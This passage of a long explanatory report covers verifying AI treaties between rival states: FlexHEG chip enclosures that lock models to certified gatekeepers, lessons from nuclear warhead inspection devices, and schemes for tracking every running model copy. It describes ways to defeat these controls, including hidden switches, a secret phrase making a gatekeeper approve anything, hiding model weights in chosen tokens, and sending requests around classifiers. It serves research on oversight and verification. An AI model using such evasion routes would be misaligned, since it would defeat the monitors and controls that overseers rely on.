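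But the host would also own these chips, and researchers with physical access have defeated the attestation of commercial processors. According to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Nvidia, which designs most of the AI chips in use, did not claim in early 2025 that its protected mode could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### A second computer in a sealed box

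One detailed proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. Dalrymple came up with the concept, and *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a way for states to verify agreements about AI while keeping their work private. ARIA then commissioned a fuller three-part study. Ammann, who later took over the Safeguarded AI programme, co-wrote the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

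A FlexHEG device puts an AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a small second computer, the *guarantee processor*. In the strongest design, everything that enters or leaves the chip goes through this processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. Petrie and Aarne call a component in that position an *interlock*. An interlock lets designers treat the AI chip largely as a black box, which helps if the chip's maker won't reveal how the chip works or if one side doesn't trust the maker.

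The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the owner. A mesh of conductors in the walls changes its electrical properties if somebody breaks through, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

A cheaper enclosure would only show signs of damage, like a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough when the host wants to cheat without getting caught. But a host that breaks a treaty openly doesn't mind leaving marks, so a chip meant to refuse certain work has to become useless before anyone can disable the guarantee processor.

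### How the lock might work

Suppose two states agree that the model controlling a power grid may run only with its certified gatekeeper. The mechanisms in the FlexHEG study could enforce this in roughly six steps:

1. The host trains the model on FlexHEG devices, which release the weights only in encrypted form and only to a list of approved devices.
2. Both states sign a rule that identifies the weights and the gatekeeper by their hashes. A guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it.
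3. When the operator starts the model, the guarantee processor loads the gatekeeper and compares its hash with the one in the rule. Only if they match does it decrypt the weights, inside the enclosure.
4. If the model needs several devices, their guarantee processors first exchange keys. Intermediate results then travel between them in encrypted form, and no other device can read them.
5. The model proposes settings for the grid. The guarantee processor passes these to the gatekeeper and releases only the ones it approves.
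6. If somebody opens an enclosure, the device erases its keys.

The hash comparison would show whether the gatekeeper is the certified one. Mediation would also be much stronger than in the earlier designs, because an operator can't read a rejected proposal off a screen if it never leaves the enclosure.

FlexHEG devices could log every device to which they have sent a model's weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a state could combine these logs with other records to prove that nobody has ever deployed the model without its safeguards.

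However, the lock works only if the weights have never left the devices in readable form. A host already has readable copies of its current models, and it could load one onto a FlexHEG device as though it were some other program. To stop this, the guarantee processor would have to recognise what the AI chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne prefer a method in which the host's software declares each mathematical operation and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample to check the declarations. They want the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip for this, and they say the method still needs significant research.

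The rule would also need exceptions, since developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. FlexHEG devices could require a signed licence for each such test. If the rival state had to sign the licence, the host would have to disclose at least that a test was taking place.

A FlexHEG device also doesn't make the gatekeeper more effective. If an operator asks a model to find flaws in a computer system, the device can't determine whether the operator intends to repair or exploit them.

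### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts already exist. Plenty of devices reject start-up software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne's version, which counts signatures from several parties, is a short piece of pseudocode. Network cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second, and Amazon uses its own cards to help isolate customers from each other. Nvidia's protected mode could attest to what a machine had loaded, but in April 2025 it did not yet work across multiple servers, and the largest models need more than one.

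The interlock that would connect these parts and block unapproved outputs was still a proposal. An existing FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use at high resolution. These measurements can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing, but they don't block outputs. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules" and recommended developing simpler controls in parallel, such as chips that need a licence to keep working.

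Companies also sell enclosures that respond to tampering, though for much smaller processors that store keys and perform encryption. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model was broken. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but can't estimate what it would cost per device.

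An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a small security processor. It can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are another problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. Not every fault would require a technician to open an enclosure, but frequent repairs would give a host an excuse to open it. The alternative is to seal in spare chips and leave the broken ones in place.

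Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, cited the HACMS helicopter programme as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. HACMS is good evidence that the guarantee processor's software could be written this way, but the programme excluded physical attacks, so it is not evidence that the enclosure would withstand them. Dalrymple divided feasibility into six smaller problems and acknowledged that some remained open.

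### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG devices in large data centres by 2027. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in October 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

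Retrofitting existing chips should be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne allow two to four years for deployment if the device fits easily into existing systems. They suggest replacing the network card, because it already handles traffic between servers and because other companies can make it.

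The suggested project would cost between $10 million and $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large AI data centre. But it aims for an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, and gives lower priority to one that responds by disabling the chip. It could therefore help an inspector detect tampering, but it would not stop a host that tampered openly.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They expect a determined state to be able to get around both security features inside the AI chip and external devices such as FlexHEGs until research has advanced substantially. They think features inside the chip would ultimately give the clearest view of what it is doing, but one side may not trust the supplier, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.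 External devices are easier to retrofit and to optimise for security, although the strongest versions also need redesigned hardware around the chip.

This fits the two-year estimate, because a device can be ready to install well before it can withstand attacks by a state. Scher and Thiergart themselves doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such attacks, and note that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. An early FlexHEG device would probably need seals, cameras and regular visits as well.

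Export rules could create demand for this kind of hardware. The United States published its AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025. From 2026, it would have required certain foreign data centres to protect the weights of restricted models even from rogue employees with physical access, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme with open results.

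### Chips without the device

Even a perfect FlexHEG device has no effect on chips outside it, and millions of ordinary chips already exist. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a census of the powerful ones, followed by a recall to retrofit as many as possible. They think the census could cover nearly all of them because a few large companies own most of them. But they concede that it would be hard to prove that no government has a secret data centre.

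They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, on the grounds that people with only these cards couldn't obtain the weights of powerful models. The scheme therefore depends on the weights staying secure. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a model. The host could then run it on any suitable chips it had kept back, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

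A state with its own chip industry can also leave the scheme by making chips without the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* replies that such an exit would be gradual and that monitors at the factories could notice it. A simple model in the study suggests that an agreement could survive under three conditions:

- other states detect a defection early enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at or below 75 per cent;
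- each state puts the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more;
- no state thinks victory would be more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

These figures are roughly the break-even point. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race is worth nothing, defection is worth about

> 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

Unlike the game in Dalrymple's programme thesis, this model accounts for how quickly others detect cheating, but its conclusion depends on the speed assumed. If a hidden factory raised the defector's chance of winning to 90 per cent, defection would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

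Weapons present a similar problem on a smaller scale. A state could put a FlexHEG device in a drone to show what limits it had programmed into the drone's software, then replace the device with an ordinary chip when war began. According to the study, preventing such a swap is very difficult.

### When the lock becomes a weapon

A device that can refuse to run a model could also refuse to run anything else. Designers can make the device stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. This is more reliable than a remote stop signal, which the owner could block before it reached the chip. The study also considers devices that stop if the owner fails to install an update, perhaps every three months. Whoever signs the licences or updates could shut down a rival's data centres by withholding them.

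The usual safeguard is to require several signatures, and Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. But this doesn't work well with only two states. If a licence needs both signatures, either state can disable the other's chips by withholding its own. If one signature is enough, the host can sign for itself. A third signatory could break the tie, but the two states would have to find one they both trusted.

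Another option is a *baseline ruleset*, a minimum set of uses that nobody can take away, so the owner could keep running approved models even without a licence. But nobody could force the owner to fix a security flaw in these permanent rules.

*Binding commitments* seem better suited to a gatekeeper. The host locks its own devices to a rule for a fixed period and can't undo it, while the rival can confirm the commitment but can't switch anything off. If both states promise to renew well before the expiry date, a missed renewal gives the other side some warning. But after the expiry date, the host is free to run the model without its gatekeeper.

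A hidden back door would bypass all these arrangements. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use one to disable a rival's chips or to introduce subtle errors into its AI development. They compare the second possibility to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. To reduce the risk, the designers keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

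### Getting two rivals to accept the same device

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. This concentration makes production easier to supervise, but it also gives those companies and their governments a lot of influence over the lock. For example, manufacturers usually have to sign any change to a chip's internal software. A separate network card with an open design would reduce dependence on these companies, though whoever runs the data centre would still have to cooperate.

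Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to be too weak for a treaty between rivals, partly because manufacturers rush to release new chips. They propose that both sides publish the design and justify every choice in it. Publication may not be enough, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. The two sides could instead design the device together. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can't prove physical defences correct as they can with software.

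If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, as with the paired processors for attestation, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. But either side could still sabotage the device by making its processor disagree, and both would have to trust the enclosure around the pair. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. They think the project could survive even if this duplication raised the extra cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

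Once the states have agreed on a design, they have to check that the factories follow it. Representatives of each bloc would work in the factories, monitor them by camera, and control which designs the machines can produce. A separate organisation would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would then take a random sample of finished devices, try to break into them, and examine some of the chips in microscopic detail.

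| Measure | Tampering it could catch | Tampering it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open or joint design | Back doors and deliberate weaknesses in the plans | Changes in the factory or after delivery |
| Supervised manufacture | Altered production runs and substituted parts | Flaws in the agreed design |
| Random allocation to test sites and buyers | A bad batch meant for one customer | A flaw in every device |
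| Close examination of a sample | Large numbers of chips that differ from the plans | A handful of altered chips |
| Seals, cameras and later inspections | Opened, moved or missing devices | Flaws present from the start |

Sampling works much better against large-scale cheating than against a single altered device. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in a thousand. If a host slips in *n* altered devices, and the test always recognises one, the chance of catching at least one is

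> 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of discovery is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices, less than 10 per cent for 100, and 0.1 per cent for one. A host would need many altered devices to train a large model in secret, and would run a serious risk of discovery, but it might need only one to extract a model's weights.

Dalrymple originally imagined a device so secure that it would never have to report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. In the 2025 study, he and his co-authors concluded that this was probably not achievable, at least for early versions. They expect inspectors will have to examine the devices from time to time, so somebody will have to keep a register of their owners and locations.

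## Measuring devices that rival states built together to inspect nuclear warheads

Nuclear scientists have been trying since the late 1980s to build an inspection device that two rival states could trust. Russian and American laboratories finished one in 2009, but they never settled how the Americans could be sure the Russians hadn't rigged it.

Most arms treaties have avoided verifying warheads themselves. Under New START and the INF treaty, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), the parties checked the dismantling of delivery systems such as bombers and cruise missiles. If a treaty limited warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object a state offered for dismantling was a real warhead, because the state could otherwise hand over fakes and keep the originals. Measuring the object's radiation is the obvious test, but a full measurement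 would reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how that material is arranged. Nuclear states guard this information closely, and many people argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to share it.

### A closed box that answers yes or no

The usual solution is an *information barrier*. A radiation detector measures the object inside a closed system, which compares the result with criteria both sides agreed on. The inspector sees only a green or red light.

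The host must be sure that this box leaks nothing, and specialists call the host's approval process *certification*. The inspector must be sure that the light shows a true measurement, and checking this is called *authentication*. The word "certification" can mislead here, because certifying a gatekeeper means proving what it blocks. A certified measuring device has only been approved as keeping the host's secrets, and it could still be rigged to show a false result.

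Authentication and certification are each fairly easy alone. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that doing both is hard because the barrier that hides the secrets also hides the evidence that the machine works as claimed. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the machine in private.

Testing the machine is not enough, because it may contain a *hidden switch*, a feature that lets the host make it work correctly during tests and give false results in use. Tolk (2007) warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that performance tests will not detect such a switch. Alexander Glaser, a physicist quoted by Princeton Engineering (2019), points out that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can get a green light whenever it wants.

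Designers can choose the criteria in two ways. An *attribute* system checks a few general properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A *template* system compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a missile. Template systems can use simpler detectors and finish a measurement in minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the recording, which is secret.

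### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, began to study how the agency could verify material from dismantled weapons. The two states wanted the agency to do this while the material was still in a secret form. All three worked on the initial design of an attribute system called the AVNG. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the final version and a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built it.

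The AVNG tested whether a sealed canister contained plutonium, whether the plutonium weighed more than 2 kilograms, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. A low ratio is typical of plutonium made for weapons.

The device had an open mode, which displayed the full measurements of non-secret test sources, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. Good results in the open mode would mean little if a hidden switch could make the device behave differently in the secure mode, so the designers used two computers. The control computer registered which mode was on, while the measurement computer did the same calculations for every canister. Data could pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back, so the measurement computer could not detect whether it was being tested, provided the Russians had built it to the design.

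*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes three days of tests in Sarov in June 2009. A source with 3.5 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.07 got three green lights. The device also gave correct results for 1-kilogram sources, which were too light, for a source with a ratio of 0.25, and for a canister that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but held no plutonium. When the operators opened a door in secure mode or cut the power, the system shut down as designed.

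The American observers followed each morning's work by telephone from a conference room in an open area, then watched a video of it in the afternoon. To confirm that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at the camera at unplanned moments. Each morning they also handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which then appeared in that day's recording. They chose which source came next, and when they had the operators try calibrating with an empty canister, the calibration failed, as it should have.

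These checks are good evidence that the Americans saw that day's measurements, but little evidence of what was inside the electronics. The Americans knew the design well from years of joint reviews and had checked test data on the plutonium sources. But Russians had made the sources, built the machine and operated the camera. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010) write that such measures add layers of confidence but will generally not produce certainty.

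In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) assumes that the host will provide the equipment even when both sides design it, because the host has to satisfy the safety and security rules of its own nuclear sites. He calls authentication an ongoing research question. He concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together, with a great deal of work. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, but the project took so long that many of the people working on it were replaced.

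The Americans hosted an earlier demonstration in August 2001, where they showed a Russian delegation an American attribute system that measured a secret plutonium item, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the visitors chose a sample for remeasurement and could look at the equipment up close. Seeing the equipment in person is better than watching a video, but the visitors couldn't tell what the chips did by looking at a circuit board.

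The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, when new governments in Washington and Moscow declared it a success and left each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report on a seminar with two former IAEA officials, those negotiations never took place, and the question of how to authenticate the instruments was still unresolved. The parties left a model agreement, which Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think states could still use.

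### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain could not lawfully teach Norway about warhead design, so the team started with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that everyone could discuss freely, in place of weapons material. A second device checked the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. It was light, ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial components.

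In 2012, the team tested the second device at Dounreay in Scotland on several hundred grams of plutonium at a time. It then improved the device's accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. The team also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier for an inspector to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a compiler has to translate it for the processor. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the processor executes.

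In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors from the fictional state of Luvania who visited a warhead store in "Torland", actually a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report by the two countries, says that the hosts withheld the building plans and restricted where the inspectors could walk, so the inspectors could not work out how somebody might divert material. The hosts also would not discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the host might "spoof" the measurement from outside the device.

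The mediation problem also arises in nuclear warhead inspections, because even a detector that works correctly gives a wrong result if the host can place a second radiation source behind the wall.

Norway and the United Kingdom describe their device as a research tool and say that several factors would make it hard to use in practice. They began by working on the technology but came to think that its value depended largely on the rest of the inspection. At their 2011 workshop, experts from 12 non-nuclear states and the United States widely accepted that jointly trusted equipment still needed major development.

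### Random choice, seals and custody

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose a procedure that gives both sides a final look at the equipment without letting either examine the same unit last:

1. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include a component that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical units.
3. The inspector picks one unit at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
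4. The inspector takes the chosen units apart in its own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the unit they will use.
6. They measure the warhead with it.

Suppose the host makes ten units and rigs one of them. The inspector randomly picks one unit to use in the inspection and three to dismantle, leaving six spares. The rigged unit can help the host cheat only if the inspector picks it for the inspection, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. There is a 30 per cent chance that the inspector finds it by dismantling it, and a 60 per cent chance that it ends up unused among the spares.

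The host could rig more units, which makes it more likely that one is used but also that one is found:

| Rigged units out of ten | Chance that dismantling three finds at least one | Chance that a rigged unit is used and none is found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host's best chance of cheating successfully is therefore about 13 per cent, and it comes with a 53 per cent chance of being caught. Few states would take that risk for a single warhead. A host that rigged one unit in ten for each of five inspections would have an 83 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

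Having the inspector choose devices at random works better for warhead detectors than for AI chips. A rigged detector helps the host only if the inspector happens to choose it, while a host may need only one altered chip and can pick which one.

The percentages hold only if the inspector can recognise a rigged unit on taking it apart and nobody modifies or swaps a unit after the selection. To detect rigging, inspectors can compare components with a trusted "golden copy" under X-rays and microscopes. Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously so that the seller doesn't know which ones to alter. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, point out that random selection gives the inspector unlimited time with the dismantled units, but the inspector must also know that nothing has happened to the one in use, which may be a large machine many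 miles inside the host's territory.

Seals and custody are supposed to provide that knowledge. A seal shows whether somebody has opened an enclosure, and custody means that trusted people or cameras have kept a unit in view. The inspector needs custody of the unit in use and the ones on their way to its laboratory. The host also needs custody of the unit in use from the moment the host certifies it, in case the inspector adds a transmitter. After the measurement the inspector may never get that unit back, because it could still contain secret data. Tolk therefore rules out random selection once a system has measured a sensitive item.

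MacArthur, Hauck and Thron assume that both states are committed to the treaty. They add that the host has a reason to behave because it will be the inspector on the next visit. This is a fair starting assumption for engineers, but it leaves out the host an inspecting state worries about most, one that isn't committed to the treaty.

### A processor too old to be rigged

Taking a unit apart is of little use if nobody can tell what its chips do, and modern processors have billions of transistors. Kütt and Glaser (2019) therefore built the prototype described in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* around an early-1980s Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, a MOS 6502 made in the same period to a 1970s design, has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica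 from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other processor may be better understood.

Their second argument is that nobody in the 1970s expected this chip to be used in a warhead inspection, so nobody had a reason to hide a switch in it for that purpose. The switch would also have had to work against software that hadn't been written yet.

The prototype uses a template. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes, and sorts them into 12 broad bands of energy. If *T* is the template's count in a band and *M* the measured count, the computer calculates

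> χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² / T

A band with 10,000 counts in the template and 10,500 in the measurement would add 25 to the total. The object passes if the total stays below a limit. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set this limit at 100, but real treaty partners would negotiate it. They used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a weak caesium source as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the results were clearly distinct. The whole program takes only about 4,000 bytes.

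The experiment shows that a very simple computer can handle the measurements, but not that states would accept it. Kütt and Glaser didn't test it on plutonium or a warhead. They also had to add two circuit boards of their own design, one of which digitises the detector's signal before the old processor receives it. The designs are public, but a host could tamper with these boards as with any new hardware. The age argument applies only to old chips, and factories still make the 6502, so inspectors would need to confirm where a particular chip came from or compare it with the original under a microscope. The secret template also needs safe storage, for which Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards.

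In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a proof of concept from separate analog components. It counts only neutrons in chosen energy ranges. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes an attempt to find tampering in the kind of detector that an American template system used.

None of the three efforts produced a device that inspectors have used under a treaty in force. In 2019, Kütt and Glaser wrote that after thirty years no system had satisfied both the host and the inspector, and that distrust of the electronics had prevented the use of such measurements in arms control. New START has since expired, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement is in force.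 Politics partly explains why no device has been used, since governments decided to end the Trilateral Initiative, but the engineers hadn't solved authentication by then either.

### From warheads to gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is in some ways easier to test than a warhead detector. Functional tests of a detector need kilograms of plutonium in the host's own building, and inspectors would find it hard to hide from the host which test source is in the machine. With a gatekeeper, an inspecting state could mix thousands of test proposals with the model's real ones at almost no cost. A one-way link like the AVNG's might keep the gatekeeper from distinguishing the test proposals from the real ones.

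The proof would fail if the gatekeeper's code contained a hidden switch, such as a secret phrase that made it approve anything, so the inspecting state would need random selection only for the hardware. The proof checker could be nearly as small as Kütt and Glaser's program, but predicting power flows on a national grid is far beyond a 1 MHz processor.

The gatekeeper has a major disadvantage compared with a warhead detector because it must keep working indefinitely. Once a detector has checked a warhead and its light has come on, inspectors can seal the warhead and follow it until it is dismantled. A gatekeeper on a power grid would have to check a proposal every five minutes for years, and the seals and custody would have to last as long. Once the gatekeeper has handled secret data about the grid, the host may also refuse to let the inspecting state take it away for examination, just as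 it might with a used detector.

Software also changes much faster than these procedures allow. The AVNG demonstration came 13 years after the Trilateral Initiative began, while Anthropic replaced a safeguard within two days of a release. The two states could freeze the proof checker and confine all changes to the world model and the safety specification. But a new specification can permit actions that the old one blocked, so the inspecting state would still have to review each change.

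Warheads are also countable objects. A state can hide some by never bringing them to the detector, but each hidden warhead is still a physical object containing scarce material, and each real warhead that is measured and then dismantled leaves the state with one fewer. Putting a model behind a gatekeeper doesn't reduce what the host has, because the host can keep a second copy that never passes through the gatekeeper.

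## Treaty designs that try to account for every running copy

Treaty designers have to deal with that second copy first, because an inspector can't check the gatekeeper on a machine it doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for verifying that a safety measure runs alongside a model: the inspecting state must know about every running copy, and every copy it knows about must have the measure applied. The first condition is the coverage claim, and the second is identity and mediation, repeated for each copy.

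### Keeping the weights in a few buildings

To meet the first condition, Scher and Thiergart favour confining the weights to the data centre that trained the model, or to a handful of sites, and monitoring those sites closely. Developers already want to protect their weights from theft, so much of this work would be worth doing without a treaty. But the inspecting state also needs to be confident that the host's own guards and administrators couldn't smuggle out a copy.

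Accounting for every running copy would take joint work on security and probably continuous monitoring. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and control what leaves the site. Scher and Thiergart think the preparation would take one to five years, and possibly longer against the most capable states. They also want AI data centres kept apart from military sites and other computing, so that close inspection exposes fewer unrelated secrets.

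Another of their proposals, meant to prevent secret training runs, could help. It would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and limit the connection out of each group to about 1 megabit per second, which is enough for text but far too slow for training. An inspector can confirm the limit by looking at the equipment, without seeing any code. At that speed, loading or stealing Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 75 days.

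But the limit applies to each group separately, so a host with 128 groups could send a different part of the file out of each one and get the whole model out in about 14 hours. Scher and Thiergart would also allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours, because the site would otherwise be unusable. Inspectors would have to supervise those transfers and limit the total traffic leaving the building.

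Someone could also smuggle the weights out in the model's answers, hiding a few bits at a time in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tests a defence against this. A language model chooses each token partly at random. If the host has to take its random numbers from a fixed seed, a separate server can repeat the calculation and estimate how likely the model was to choose each token. Tokens chosen to carry a message then stand out as unlikely, although small numerical differences between machines still let a smuggler hide some data.

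For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models in the experiments, less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information could carry stolen weights, at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. If the model takes up a terabyte and the site sends out about a terabyte a day, theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one, though a model can stay in service for longer than that. At this error rate, a million honest checks would produce about 100 false alarms, and the method flags ordinary software bugs as well as theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues this work with statistical tests meant to stay valid however often an inspector looks at the results.

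These checks help confirm that an output came from the declared model, but they would not detect a missing gatekeeper, because an output the model really produced passes whether or not a gatekeeper checked it.

Scher and Thiergart also mention a more speculative way to track copies, in which a monitored centre would compute one small but essential part of the model, such as a single layer, while the rest ran anywhere. Nobody could then use the model undetected. However, a host could try to train a replacement for the missing layer, using the many examples it would have of what that layer does.

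### A rival's filter on the host's traffic

For the second condition, Scher and Thiergart mainly discuss an output classifier, similar to the filters on commercial models. One country would write the classifier and the other would run it on every request and answer. The classifier could report only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee on an isolated site might examine whatever it flagged. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the classifier would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model.

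They think such a classifier could miss many violations and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many requests, and catching one of those requests would be enough to expose it. That reasoning fits a secret weapons project better than a power grid, where one bad setting could cause a blackout.

Verifying the classifier is difficult mainly because the host can send requests around it. To prevent that, the chips would have to refuse any request the classifier hadn't processed, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to enforce this against a state. The treaty also has to define the banned activity in a way a classifier can detect, which is fairly easy for all cybersecurity work but harder for offensive cyber operations alone. And somebody has to examine the flagged requests, which may be among the host's most sensitive.

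A certified gatekeeper would avoid some of this. Its safety specification is precise, and both states can read its code. Scher and Thiergart would hide the classifier's workings from the host so the host couldn't search for wordings that get past it. The host would then have to run a rival's secret program on its most sensitive traffic, which seems a lot to ask.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: that the host has described its declared computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that the declared sites do nothing else, and that no undeclared sites exist. A host can cheat by getting past any one of them, so a treaty is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

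They then propose six *layers*, each a set of methods that covers all four checks. Three layers use technology and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it could reveal about a missing gatekeeper | Readiness | What it exposes of the host's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | A signed record of a run without the gatekeeper | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Little, if the protection works |
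| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared software | Nobody has solved the analysis; the fullest version needs redesigned hardware | Samples of internal data, in readable form |
| Physical sensors, with re-running | Results that nobody can reproduce, or unexplained chip time | Power meters exist, but trusted data centres and much of the analysis don't | Power readings, plus weights and logs inside a trusted data centre |
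| Whistleblowers | A bypass or secret copy that an employee knows about | Less than a year | The answers to agreed questions, with some risk of wider leaks |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Less than a year | Much the same |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases or uses | Already in operation | Anything the spies can find |

The layers are meant to reinforce each other. For instance, a host might need engineers who can defeat the chip features, and any of them could reveal the tampering.

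Baker and colleagues designed this scheme for thousands of AI chips used over several months, which is the scale of a large training project or a mass-market service. A single copy of a model can run on far fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart put the minimum at around ten for some of the best models of 2024. A treaty could therefore work as its designers intended and still miss a copy running without its gatekeeper.

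Of the layers that don't depend on the AI chip, network taps come closest to checking mediation. A tap is a separate device that records a random sample of the data passing between servers or between individual chips. Analysts would compare the recordings with the programs the host says it is running. The host would have to leave this traffic unencrypted or share the key, which would weaken its protection against spying by others. Both sides would also have to vet the tap, much as they would a warhead detector.

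A fine-grained version might need one tap for every chip, or millions of devices in total. Checking a gatekeeper may only require tapping the one line through which outputs are supposed to leave. That tap would have to record every message in full, or at least a hash of each one. It would produce a list of outputs that didn't depend on the host's own records, though it wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

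Physical sensors reveal even less about the content of the work. They measure power use, temperature and the like, from which analysts try to infer how much computing a site has done. By themselves, they can't show whether an answer went through the gatekeeper. They become useful when combined with a way to confirm what the host says it computed.

### Repeating a random sample

That confirmation comes from re-running. The host keeps a log of its model's work, and a data centre that both states trust repeats part of it. Applied to a gatekeeper, the two reports' proposals suggest a procedure like this:

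1. The host records every input, the action the model proposed, the gatekeeper's decision and the action that went out.
2. At the end of each day, it gives the inspecting state a hash of the log, so that it can't edit the entries later.
3. The two sides then select entries at random.
4. The host sends those entries to the trusted data centre, along with the gatekeeper and, if necessary, the model.
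5. The data centre repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.

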